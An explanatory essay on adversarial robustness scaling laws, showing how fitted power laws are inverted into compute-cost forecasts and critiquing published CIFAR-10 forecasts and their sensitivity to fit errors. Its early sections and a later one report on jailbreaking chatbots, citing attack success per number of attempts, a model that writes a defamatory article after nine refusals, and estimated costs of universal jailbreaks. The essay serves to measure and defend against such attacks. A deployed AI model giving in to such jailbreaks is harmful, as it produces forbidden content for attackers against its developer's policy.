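# Forecasting costs by extending adversarial robustness scaling laws beyond their data

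## What is a robustness scaling curve, and how is a cost read off it?

Adversarial robustness is how well an AI model keeps behaving correctly on inputs chosen to make it fail. To study how it depends on computation, researchers train or attack many models with different amounts of computation, measure how robust each model is, and fit a formula to the results. This formula is called a scaling law, and its graph is a robustness scaling curve. Researchers usually measure computation in FLOPs, or individual arithmetic operations. They can also solve the formula in reverse to estimate how much computation a chosen level of robustness would require. Many of the answers people care about are forecasts, because they lie far beyond any experiment yet run.

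### Attacks, and training against them

The standard example of an attacked image is a photograph of a panda. An image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, labels the original correctly but labels it a gibbon after a change too faint for the eye to see. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy presented the example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), where they found that small worst-case changes produce wrong answers with high confidence. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reproduces it as the standard case.

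For chatbots, the equivalent is a jailbreak, an attack that gets past a model's safeguards to extract an answer the developer's policy forbids. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that are each asked to write a defamatory article about a public figure. One complies at once, while the other refuses nine times before complying on the tenth attempt. A test that allows ten attempts scores both as broken, although the second took ten times the effort.

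The main defence in the scaling studies is adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked inputs so that it learns to resist them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work uses:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input, y is its correct label, θ is the model's adjustable parameters, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answers get worse. S is the set of changes the attacker may make. It is part of the threat model, the assumptions about what the attacker knows and may change. A common choice of S for images lets each pixel value change by at most 8/255 of its range. The inner "max" is a search for the allowed change δ that increases the loss most. The outer "min" is ordinary training on the inputs that search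 produces.

The search has to run again throughout training because the model keeps changing, which is why training takes so much more compute. A common recipe for images uses a ten-step search. According to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), this makes each training step take nine times as much compute as a normal one.

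For language models, the loop can be coarser. In each round of training in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) attacked the current model, added 200 attacked examples to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%.

### Putting a number on robustness

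For classifiers, the usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs the model still labels correctly after an attack. Strictly, an input should count only if the model labels it correctly under every allowed change. Researchers can't test every change, so they run strong attacks instead. Many use AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on the true one, and a better attack can lower it. Mądry and colleagues reported 46% for their classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, against their own strongest attack. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) gives 44% for the same work, the figure from a benchmark that uses AutoAttack.

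Attack success rate and robust accuracy can have different denominators, so they don't always add up to 100%. Howe and colleagues measure attack success rate only on the inputs that a classifier got right before the attack. On that definition, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy times one minus the attack success rate. A classifier with 95% clean accuracy and a 40% attack success rate has a robust accuracy of 57%, not 60%.

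Chatbot attackers can try again after a failure, so a measure of their success has to include the number of attempts. ASR@N is the share of targets, each typically one forbidden request, on which at least one of N attempts succeeds. The survival rate is one minus ASR@N, the share of targets that withstand all N attempts. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers using prompt injection, a family of attacks through a model's inputs, succeeded about half the time when they had ten tries. ASR@10 and the survival rate were therefore both roughly 50%.

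An attack success rate is weak evidence of how hard a model was to break unless it is reported with N, the number of attempts made on each request. If every attempt on a request has the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the example of p = 1%, where ninety attempts raise the chance of at least one success to about 60%.

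### Power laws and the floor beneath them

Most of the fitted formulas are power laws, y = k·x^a. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log k + a·log x, so a power law is a straight line with slope a on a graph where each step along either axis is a factor of ten. If a is −0.5, each hundredfold increase in x cuts y to a tenth of its previous value. A straight line is easy to extend beyond the data, which is much of why the method is both appealing and risky.

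Loss usually doesn't fall along a straight line forever. Researchers account for this with an irreducible loss, written E, which is the error the fitted law predicts will remain however much training is scaled up. Some of this error can come from faulty test images. For example, Bartoldson and colleagues show a picture of a horse, altered by an attack, that people no longer agree is a horse. The benchmark still counts only "horse" as correct, and no amount of training can teach a model to reliably recover a label that no longer fits the image.

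Their formula adds a term that shrinks as the model grows, a term that shrinks as the training data grow, and a constant floor, E. If a developer always divides the computing budget between model and data in the best proportion, the first two terms shrink at the same rate and can be combined into one. The result is the simpler formula used below, whose only variable is total computation, C.

### Three curves that are easy to confuse

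A robustness scaling curve can plot robustness against the defender's training compute, the size of the model, or the attacker's compute. Each of these curves is used to answer a different question.

The defender's curve shows how much training computation a given level of robustness takes. Debenedetti and colleagues adversarially trained 320 image classifiers with different sizes and recipes, divided the range of training computation into 19 bins, and kept the best robust accuracy in each bin. They then fitted a power law to these values. Such a curve describes the best recipes the researchers tried, so a better recipe would move it.

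A curve of robustness against model size does not show how much was spent on defence. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) fits one such curve to image models: attack success in percent equals 141.18 − 13.39·log10(number of parameters). The formula reaches zero at about 35 billion parameters and is negative for larger models, so it cannot hold far beyond its data. It also averages deliberate attacks with random changes and natural distortions, so it is a poor guide to the worst case.

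Without adversarial training, larger language models are not reliably more robust. Howe and colleagues attacked classifiers built on Pythia, a family of open models. On judging film reviews, the attack succeeded against the smallest model almost every time and against the largest less than 20% of the time. But on spotting spam, a model with more than fifty times as many parameters as another was easier to fool. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024), an earlier post by much of the same team, found that chance differences between training runs could affect robustness more than a doubling of size, and sometimes more than a tenfold increase.

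General ability isn't a much better predictor. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared chatbots and found little correlation between a model's score on a test of scientific knowledge and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, where 1 is a perfect fit).

The attacker's curve holds the model fixed and plots attack success against attempts or computation. It tends to be much smoother. Howe and colleagues found that success rose steadily with the attacker's computation, against both defended and undefended models. However, the curve depends on the attack as much as on the model. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured the average computation at which an attack first succeeds on half the requests. For one model with seven billion parameters, that figure ranged from about 23 trillion FLOP to about 400 trillion, depending on which of three attacks they used.

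Mixing up the axes can reverse a conclusion. In the experiments of Howe and colleagues, larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given robustness, but more FLOP, because each round took more computation. Larger models therefore look easier to defend if the axis counts attacked examples, but harder if it counts FLOP. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed the Pythia data and read off the defence computation needed at each model size to push attack success below 10%. That computation grew as the 0.60 power of model size, so a model ten times larger needs about four times as much. It still grows more slowly than the computation needed to train the model in the first place.

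### Turning the curve into a cost

For the defender's curve, write the loss on attacked inputs as

L = E + k·C^(−g)

where C is training computation, E the irreducible loss, k a constant that sets the height of the curve, and g the rate at which spending helps. To find the cost of a target loss, subtract E from both sides, which gives L − E = k·C^(−g). Then solve for C:

C = (k / (L − E))^(1/g)

Suppose a laboratory adversarially trains a series of classifiers, the smallest run using 10^18 FLOP and the largest 10^20. With C measured in units of 10^18 FLOP, suppose the fit gives E = 0.5, k = 1 and g = 0.25 (these numbers are invented). The fitted loss falls from 1.5 for the smallest run to about 0.82 for the largest. If the laboratory wants a loss of 0.6, the gap above the floor E must be 0.1, so C = (k/0.1)^(1/g) = 10^4 units, or 10^22 FLOP.

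| Target loss | Gap above E | Computation needed (FLOP) | Multiple of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.6 × 10^19 | 0.16 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 6.25 × 10^20 | 6.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 10^22 | 100 |
| 0.55 | 0.05 | 1.6 × 10^23 | 1,600 |
| 0.5 | 0 | no finite amount | – |

Halving the gap to the floor multiplies the cost by sixteen. The formula gives no finite cost at the floor itself, and the exponent that raises the cost also magnifies small errors in the fit.

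The measured range, where the curve is fitted to data, runs from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP. The last column gives the extrapolation factor, which is the forecast's computation divided by the largest value in the fit. A target loss of 1.0 has a factor below one, so the laboratory could check that forecast against runs it already has. The forecast for a loss of 0.6 depends on the curve keeping its shape up to 100 times the largest computation in the fit. A forecast with a large extrapolation factor may still be right. One way to test the method beforehand is a back-test, which fits the curve to the smaller runs only and checks whether it predicts the larger ones.

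People who want a robust classifier usually have a target accuracy in mind, so a forecast of loss also requires a conversion between loss and accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues used such a conversion to estimate that human-level robustness on CIFAR-10 would take about 10^30 FLOP.

We can invert the attacker's curve in the same way. If the survival rate falls as S = c·N^(−b), leaving a share S of targets unbroken takes N = (c/S)^(1/b) attempts. With c = 1 and b = 0.5, a hundred attempts leave 10% of targets unbroken and ten thousand leave 1%. Multiplying N by the computation each attempt uses gives the computation the attacker needs. This power law is compatible with the earlier formula, in which the chance of surviving shrinks exponentially. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that when each target follows the exponential, an average over targets of very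 unequal difficulty can still follow a power law, because the hard ones stay unbroken for longer.

### Who uses the answers

Developers have the most immediate use for these curves. In a 2024 post, Howe and colleagues expect scaling laws first to show how to get more robustness from existing methods with the same computation, and later to guide the design of defences that make better use of scale. In the long run, they argue, scaling laws could show which weaknesses will disappear as models grow and which need new algorithms, so that safety researchers can focus on the latter. A forecast of an impractically large cost is a reason to stop scaling a method and look for another.

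Security specialists have long rated systems by work factor, the effort an attacker needs to breach them. Ehghaghi and colleagues want to rate language models the same way. They argue that because perfect robustness is out of reach, defenders should aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers. Governments have a similar interest. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute needed ten minutes to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later. The institute has broken every system it has tested, but it argues that strong safeguards can still delay when dangerous uses become cheap and common, giving people time to prepare.

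In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak, one that works across most requests in at least one dangerous field. The cost in July 2026 was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they could give only a lower bound on the cost for those models. Each figure is a single point, for one toolkit in one month. A company deciding how much to spend on its next model's defences, or a regulator deciding what resistance to require, would need the curve to see how the cost changes as budgets grow.

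## What have such curves predicted for the cost of robust image classifiers?

Two groups have used robustness scaling curves to estimate how much computation it would take to solve the standard test of robust image classification, and both forecasts were pessimistic. Both groups used CIFAR-10, a set of images only 32 pixels across in ten categories, with the common attack limit of 8/255. The forecasts are not equally trustworthy, and published results already contradicted the first when it appeared.

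### An exponent of 0.01

Debenedetti and colleagues spread their 320 training runs over about two orders of magnitude of computation. They varied the size of the network, the loss function, the number of steps in the training attack, the length of training, and whether the training set included a million synthetic images. The curve they fitted to the best run in each bin was

accuracy = 50.86 × FLOPs^0.01

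with accuracy in percent and an R² of 0.76. They don't state the unit for FLOPs, but it can't be single operations. Their largest runs used roughly 5 × 10^19 operations, for which the formula would give about 80%, while their best model reached 60.14%. Counting in trillions of operations makes the numbers agree.

The slope does not depend on the units. Ten times the computation multiplies accuracy by 10^0.01, or 1.023, which would raise a classifier's accuracy from 60% to about 61.4%. Electricity use grew as the 0.95 power of computation, so that gain of 1.4 points would make the power bill nearly nine times as large. On these figures, trying to improve robustness by adding computation looks hopeless.

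But other researchers had already achieved much greater robustness. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues, lists the settings of a model that Wang, Pang and colleagues published earlier in 2023. The model was a WideResNet-70-16, a large network of a type common in this field. Debenedetti and colleagues had trained the same architecture to 59.92%. Wang and colleagues reached 70.69% by training for 2,000 epochs instead of 400 (an epoch here means training on 50,000 images) and using 50 million synthetic images instead of one million. The longer training took about five times as much computation, whereas the power law predicted that the same improvement would take about 15 million times as much. Rounding in the published exponent doesn't explain the gap, since even an exponent of 0.015 would imply a factor of 60,000.

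A second discrepancy is harder to explain. The 59.92% model was an attempt to reproduce a published recipe with a reported accuracy of 63.58%. Debenedetti and colleagues checked their code, architecture and settings against the original and still fell 3.66 points short. Closing that gap would take over 300 times more computation, according to their own curve. Some unidentified implementation detail therefore affected accuracy more than the study's hundredfold range of computing budgets did.

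So the exponent of 0.01 applies to one collection of training recipes, not to CIFAR-10 or adversarial training in general. The same experiments suggest this, since runs with synthetic images improved much faster with computation than runs without them. A separate statistical model, trained to predict a classifier's robustness from its recipe, did well on configurations it had not seen. Its three most informative inputs were the use of synthetic data, the loss function and the number of parameters. However, all of those configurations came from the same collection of recipes, and the next improvement came from outside it.

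Results for other kinds of attack show a similar pattern. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* compared 36 vision models and found that ten times more training data was associated with an attack success rate only 3.2 percentage points lower. The largest DINOv2 model, trained on carefully selected images, slightly outperformed SigLIP models trained on about 155 times as much data. Few of the 36 models had any adversarial training, so the comparison doesn't give the cost of a defence, but it is another case where the choice of data mattered more than the amount.

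Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledged that they used one small dataset and had no confidence intervals. Their most compute-intensive configuration took more than 16 days on four GPUs, so they could not repeat every run. They still recommended more work on extra training data, which turned out to be good advice.

### A formula that includes the quality of the data

Bartoldson and colleagues included data in their formula. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images. Seven generators supplied the images. With one later addition, this gave 233 combinations of model and dataset. The whole project used over 10^22 FLOP.

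The measure of data quality was the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones. A lower FID is better, and zero means the statistics match exactly. The seven generators' scores ranged from 1.65 to 35.54.

They fitted the results in three ways:

- Approach 1 takes the lowest loss at each level of computation and draws a power law through those points. It has no floor and no term for data quality, so each generator needs its own curve.
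- Approach 2 has the model, data and floor terms already described, and lets data quality shift both the data term and the floor.
- Approach 3 lets poor data limit the benefit of adding more of it. This form could fit all seven generators at once, including the worst, which Approach 2 handled badly.

Approach 2 produced the headline forecast. With N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training images, it can be written

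L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + B′ / D^0.23 + E′

where E′ = 0.48 × (1 + FID)^0.16 and B′ = 9.89 × (1 + FID)^(−0.28). Worse data raises the floor E′. It also shrinks B′, so there is less to gain from adding more images of the same kind.

These numbers are based on less evidence than the figure of "233 combinations" implies. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated the five basic parameters using only runs with the best generator, of which there were 40. They then excluded small networks trained on large datasets, whose losses were higher than the formula allowed. Their stated rule leaves 28 runs. They used runs with three more generators to estimate the two exponents for data quality.

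The formula accurately predicted the losses on two held-out generators, with FIDs of 1.76 and 14.26, which were the only remaining ones that Approach 2 could plausibly handle. The second prediction is an extrapolation to worse data, since the highest FID used in the fit was 6.79, but the headline forecast extrapolates to better data.

All three approaches indicated that the previous record holder, a 267-million-parameter model from Wang and colleagues, was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. The team tested this by training a network of 79 million parameters with the same training budget. It reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger model. The team then trained a network of 366 million parameters on 500 million images, 300 million of them distinct, and reached a new record of 73.71%.

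The approaches agree less well when extrapolated far from the data. For 10^25 FLOP and images with an FID of 1.76, they predict losses of 0.50, 0.61 and 0.63. These differences would greatly change any cost calculated from the losses.

### What "human-level" means here

To find out whether the floor came from a flaw in the formula or in the test, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the 2,629 images, out of 10,000, that their best model misclassified under AutoAttack. Three people labelled each image and rated their confidence, and GPT-4 also labelled the images.

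The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four people gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By that rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the classifier, often because the attack had added features of another animal. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

On average, the people gave the original label for about 64% of the 2,629 images. If they got the other 7,371 right, their accuracy on the full test would be 90.46%. On the same assumption, GPT-4's would be 85.31%.

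The 90.46% has several weaknesses as a target:

- The three people were members of the research team.
- Nobody showed them the 7,371 images that the model classified correctly, so the figure is an upper bound on how they would have scored on these attacked images.
- They also made mistakes on the original versions of the 2,629 images, where their average was 25% higher. If that means percentage points, they mislabelled about 11% of the originals, which accounts for some 3 of the 9.5 points they lost overall. Those errors come from small, difficult photographs and have nothing to do with the attack.
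- The attack was aimed at one particular classifier. Earlier work that the authors cite found that people are fooled more easily when the classifier under attack is more robust. A better model might therefore produce images that people find harder, and the human score would fall.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) gives some independent, though informal, support for the claim that the 8/255 limit doesn't guarantee an unchanged image. It describes a lecture audience that saw attacked images within the same limit and, given a short list of classes, chose the one the attacker was aiming for.

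The gap between human and model accuracy is about 17 points with or without the invalid images. Excluding them raises the estimated human accuracy to 96.46% and the model's to 79.49%.

The human ceiling near 90% is specific to this attack and these images. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, six people scored above 93% at every level of difficulty on photographs partly covered by geometric patterns, while most of the models tested deteriorated badly.

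A classifier that matched the human score might still not categorize images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. On images designed to make a given classifier disagree with another, that classifier's answer matched a participant's about half the time, which is chance. The majority choice of the other participants matched the participant's answer 85% to 87% of the time. The classifiers were for ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs with 1,000 categories, and the researchers picked the images to expose disagreement. The result is still a reason to read "human-level" in the cost forecast narrowly, as a score on one test.

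### Working the forecast forward

The published parameters are enough to check the estimate that human-level performance would take 10^30 FLOP. Bartoldson and colleagues equate this to about 3,000 years on 25,000 leading GPUs.

Adversarial training in their set-up uses about 7,822 × N × D operations. A budget of 10^30 therefore allows N × D = 1.28 × 10^26. The split that minimises the loss, assuming perfect data, is about 2.8 trillion parameters and 45 trillion images. (CIFAR-10 itself has 50,000 training images.) The three terms of the formula are then

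L = 0.0069 + 0.0072 + 0.48 = 0.494

The team converted loss (L) to accuracy using a straight line fitted to their own models: accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L. A loss of 0.494 gives an accuracy of 88.7%. With unlimited computation, the loss would fall to its floor of 0.48, which gives 89.8%.

Both numbers are below the human figure of 90.46%. Matching it would require a loss of 0.471, which is below the floor, so with the published parameters no amount of computation is enough. Part of the discrepancy could be rounding. If the true floor were 0.475, which also rounds to 0.48, the ceiling would rise to 90.1%, still slightly short. The choice of attack widens the gap. The formula predicts accuracy under a 40-step attack that takes less computation than AutoAttack and tends to give results about one point higher, whereas the human study used images from AutoAttack. Under AutoAttack, the ceiling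 is nearer 89%.

The figure of 10^30 FLOP is probably best understood as a very loose estimate, read from a graph where the curve is almost flat, close to the human line. Between 10^28 and 10^32 FLOP, the predicted accuracy rises only from 88.0% to 89.2%, so a small change in the target can change the compute needed ten-thousandfold. When model and data grow together in the best proportion, the gap above the floor shrinks as the 0.117 power of compute, so halving the gap takes about 370 times more compute.

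Perfect data is also a strong assumption. The same formula gives much lower figures for the best data in the experiments:

| Training computation (FLOP) | Accuracy with the best data tested (FID 1.65) | Accuracy with perfect data (FID 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 73.3% | 77.8% |
| 10^22 | 75.7% | 80.6% |
| 10^24 | 79.1% | 84.4% |
| 10^26 | 81.0% | 86.7% |
| 10^28 | 82.1% | 88.0% |
| 10^30 | 82.8% | 88.7% |
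| No limit | 83.7% | 89.8% |

The ceiling is about 84% with the better of today's generators. The well-known plateau "near 90%" assumes perfect data, which nobody has. The plateau's close match with the human score is the main reason to think the floor comes from invalid images, and I expect that argument to be less convincing once readers see the assumption about data. The match also depends on the choice of formula, since Approach 3 has a floor of 0.52 for perfect data, which converts to about 87%.

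Bartoldson and colleagues found that the weaker attacks used in training can also create invalid images. If these mislabelled images hold the models back, filtering them out could lower the floor even for perfect data. The team suggested this but didn't test it.

### What the experiments tested

The largest run behind Approach 2 used 316 million parameters and 100 million images, or about 2.5 × 10^20 FLOP. The record-setting model used about 1.4 × 10^21, an extrapolation factor of nearly six. Given that model's size, its 500 million images and an FID of 1.65, the formula predicts 73.6% robust accuracy. The measured result was 73.71% under AutoAttack, or perhaps 74.7% under the attack that the formula describes. An error of about one point is good, particularly because the actual run repeated some images and included real CIFAR-10 photographs, neither of which the formula covers.

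The headline forecast extrapolates by a factor of about four billion, or more than nine orders of magnitude beyond the fit, while the successful prediction covers less than one order of magnitude. A formula with a different floor could have passed the same test, because at 10^21 FLOP the terms that shrink with scale still contribute substantially to the loss and can offset an error in the floor. At 10^30 FLOP those terms contribute almost nothing, so the forecast depends almost entirely on the floor.

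Besides extending computation, the forecast extrapolates data quality from an FID of 1.65 to zero. It also applies the line relating accuracy to loss at a loss of 0.49, although the lowest loss among the runs in the fit was about 0.73. The line fits the measured models very well (R² = 0.98), but the relationship can't stay linear down to a loss of zero, where the line gives an accuracy of 126%.

The formula predicts that ten times the computation of the record model, or 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP, would give about 76% with data of the same quality. Someone could check this at moderate expense. A result of 80% would show that the curve is too pessimistic, while 74% would suggest that the plateau is lower than anyone has claimed.

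### Results since 2024

Nobody appears to have published such a run. RobustBench, the public leaderboard for this test, still ranked the 73.71% model first in April 2026, and none of its CIFAR-10 entries for this attack was dated 2025 or 2026. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 98 robust models in the same category, all from 2018 to 2024. The record had previously risen steadily, from 44% for the classifier of Mądry and colleagues to about 66% in 2020 and 71% in 2023.

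MeanSparse adds a filtering step to the already trained 73.71% model. The modified model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but only 73.10% under a stronger attack, which is below the original model's score.

The best result outside the leaderboard comes from Wu and colleagues, who replaced the WideResNet with a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and learns which patches to relate to one another. Their larger model reached 74.97% in a 2025 conference paper (one of its tables has 74.94%). The computation in the table below is estimated from network size and length of training.

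| Model | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Training computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16, Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 70.69% | 2 × 10^20 |
| Smaller vision transformer, 2,000 epochs, Wu and colleagues | 71.31% | 1 × 10^20 |
| WideResNet-94-16, Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.71% | 1.4 × 10^21 |
| Larger vision transformer, 10,000 epochs, Wu and colleagues | 74.97% | 2 × 10^21 |

The larger transformer did this with worse data than the WideResNet it overtook. It used 50 million distinct synthetic images, with an FID of about 1.82, instead of 300 million. For that data and that budget, the WideResNet formula gives just under 74%. Reaching 74.97% on the WideResNet curve would take roughly three times the computation, and more after accounting for AutoAttack being the harsher measure. So changing the architecture has moved the curve a little, as changing the data did in 2023.

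This is only weak evidence against the forecast. Progress of about one point fits the slow growth that Bartoldson and colleagues predicted, and they had themselves called for better architectures. The lack of movement on the leaderboard isn't strong confirmation either, because the formula predicts small gains from large increases in computation, and no one seems to have tried a large increase since 2024. It's hard to tell whether researchers stopped scaling up because the forecast was right or because they believed it.

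None of these curves include the accuracy that robust classifiers lose on images nobody has attacked. Bunzel compared robust and ordinary classifiers on such images. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models averaged 93.65% accuracy, nearly six points below the best ordinary model. The larger transformer narrows that gap too, with 95.76%, but it still makes several times as many mistakes on these images as the best ordinary model.

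## How much does a cost forecast change when the fit barely changes?

A compute forecast can change fiftyfold when the fit barely changes. Bartoldson and colleagues left some training runs out of their main fit, then added them back to see whether the omission mattered. The irreducible loss moved from 0.48 to 0.49, and they reported that the fitted values did not change much. But the compute implied for 88% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, assuming perfect training data, rose from about 10^28 FLOP to about 6 × 10^29.

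The curve is nearly flat at high accuracy, so a small vertical error in the fit causes a large horizontal shift in the point where the curve crosses the target. Because the horizontal axis is logarithmic, that shift multiplies the forecast cost.

### Errors in the slope

The effect is easiest to see in a plain power law, accuracy = k·C^a, where C is training computation. Comparing two accuracies on the same curve removes k:

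C2 / C1 = (accuracy2 / accuracy1)^(1/a)

Raising accuracy from 60% to 70% multiplies it by 1.167. Debenedetti and colleagues published an exponent of 0.01, so the cost rises by a factor of 1.167^(1/0.01), or 1.167^100. They gave the exponent to two decimal places, so its unrounded value could be anywhere between 0.005 and 0.015.

| Exponent a | 1/a | Multiple of computation to go from 60% to 70% |
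|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 200 | 2.5 × 10^13 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 5 million |
| 0.015 | 67 | 29,000 |
| 0.25 (for comparison) | 4 | 1.9 |

Rounding alone leaves the cost forecast uncertain by nearly nine orders of magnitude. If the curve were steep, with an exponent of 0.25, the same rounding would change the forecast by just over 1%.

Taking logarithms shows that the forecast spans 0.067/a orders of magnitude, so an exponent a that is 10% too high makes the forecast about 10% too low in orders of magnitude. For a forecast of 6.7 orders of magnitude, that is an underestimate by a factor of nearly five.

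Experiments spanning two orders of magnitude of computation could not have determined the exponent much more precisely. If three curves with exponents of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.015 agree in the middle of that range, the first and third differ from the second by only about 0.7 percentage points at either end. The team's unexplained shortfall in reproducing a published recipe was 3.66 points, about five times as large.

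The published R² of 0.76 can be used to estimate roughly how much an extra decimal place in the exponent would help. For a straight line through 19 independent points, this R² implies a standard error of about 14% of the slope. If the exponent were exactly 0.01, its 95% interval would run from about 0.007 to 0.013. Going from 60% to 70% would then take between about 160,000 and 2.5 billion times the starting computation. The true uncertainty is probably larger, since the 19 points are the best runs in their bins and the formula leaves out the recipe changes that mattered most.

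### Errors in the floor

If a formula includes an irreducible loss E, its cost forecasts are also sensitive to small errors in E when the target loss is close to E. The cost depends on the gap between the two, and a fixed error in E is a larger share of a smaller gap. In the main fit of Bartoldson and colleagues, raising E alone by 0.01 multiplies the forecast cost of reaching 75% accuracy by 1.6 and that of reaching 88% by about 110.

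Three fits in their study can be compared this way. With perfect data, all three reduce to L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images.

| Fit | A | α | B | β | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach 2 (the main fit) | 6.69 | 0.24 | 9.89 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| Approach 2 with no runs dropped | 7.6 | 0.25 | 9.70 | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| Approach 3 | 6.0 | 0.24 | 6.85 | 0.22 | 0.52 |

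Turning a target accuracy into a cost takes three steps.

1. Convert accuracy to loss with the team's straight line, L = (1.2575 − accuracy)/0.7496. A target of 75% becomes a loss of 0.677, and 88% becomes 0.504.
2. Assume the best split between model and data for each budget, with C = 7822·N·D. The gap above the floor is then K·(C/7822)^(−g). Here g = αβ/(α + β), K = A·G^(−α) + B·G^β, and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).
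3. Solve for the cost: C = 7822·(K/(L − E))^(1/g).

The main fit has g = 0.1174 and K = 16.33. At 75% accuracy the gap is 0.677 − 0.48 = 0.197, and K divided by the gap is 82.9. Raising that to the power 8.51 and multiplying by 7,822 gives 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP. The refit with no runs dropped has g = 0.1198 and K = 17.24, and Approach 3 has g = 0.1148 and K = 12.85.

| Target accuracy, perfect data | Approach 2 | Approach 2, no runs dropped | Approach 3 | Highest ÷ lowest |
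|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.7 × 10^20 | 2.0 × 10^20 | 3.6 × 10^20 | 2 |
| 80% | 5.7 × 10^21 | 7.8 × 10^21 | 4.5 × 10^22 | 8 |
| 85% | 2.6 × 10^24 | 6.7 × 10^24 | 5.3 × 10^27 | 2,000 |
| 88% | 1.2 × 10^28 | 6.3 × 10^29 | never | – |

The fits agree at 75% because the compute needed is close to that of the largest run they were fitted to, about 2.5 × 10^20 FLOP. Approach 3 gives "never" for 88% because its predicted loss can't fall below 0.52, and 88% requires a loss of 0.504.

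These figures are less precise than they look because the study's published parameters are rounded. Shifting both exponents of the main fit by up to half a unit in the last published digit puts the 75% cost anywhere from 0.8 × 10^20 to 3.8 × 10^20. That range is wider than the spread between the three fits, so the published digits are too coarse to distinguish the fits at 75%. At 88%, rounding in E alone puts the main fit's cost anywhere from 2 × 10^27 to 9 × 10^28. The "never" forecast holds despite rounding, because even a floor of 0.515 is too high.

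### Where the errors come from

Researchers choose which training runs to do, which to keep and which formula to fit, and those choices can change the fitted slope or floor by more than the amounts above.

Debenedetti and colleagues keep only the best run in each bin, which may bias their curve because the best of many runs tends to be luckier than the best of a few. Suppose chance alone moves accuracy by a standard deviation of one point. The best of 30 equally good runs then scores about 2 points above their average, and the best of three about 0.8. If the low-compute bins hold 30 runs and the high-compute ones three, the curve loses 1.2 points of its rise. An exponent of 0.01 implies a total rise of only about 2.7 points over the measured range, so this bias would nearly halve the slope. Debenedetti and colleagues don't report how many runs fell in each bin, so the size of the real bias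 is unknown.

In Approach 1, Bartoldson and colleagues sampled the lowest loss at up to 1,000 compute levels, but the points come from the training curves of at most 40 runs per image generator. Neighbouring points often belong to the same run, so an error estimate that treated them as independent would be far too small.

Bartoldson and colleagues report 238 training runs and 233 combinations of model and dataset, so nearly every point is a single run. By contrast, Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, averaged more than 1,000 runs per point for a small network learning to add four-digit numbers. This was practical because each run took less than two hours on one GPU. They also found that chance differences between runs were larger in curves plotted against model size than in curves plotted against other quantities, such as the amount of data.

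The main fit leaves out every network with fewer than 100 million parameters that trained on more than 10 million good images. Bartoldson and colleagues sensibly wanted a law for models with a reasonable amount of data for their size, but the exclusion changes the forecast cost at 88%, as the comparison above shows. The dropped runs also suggest a gap in the formula, which adds a model term to a data term and can't describe a small model failing to absorb a large dataset.

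**Converting loss to accuracy.** The loss mixes performance on clean and attacked images, so two models with the same loss can differ in robust accuracy. If the line that converts loss to accuracy is off by one point in either direction, the main fit implies that 75% robust accuracy takes between 1.0 × 10^20 and 3.1 × 10^20 FLOP. At 88%, the same error gives a range of 3 × 10^26 to 1.4 × 10^31 FLOP. One point is the usual difference between AutoAttack and the less compute-intensive attack that the formula describes.

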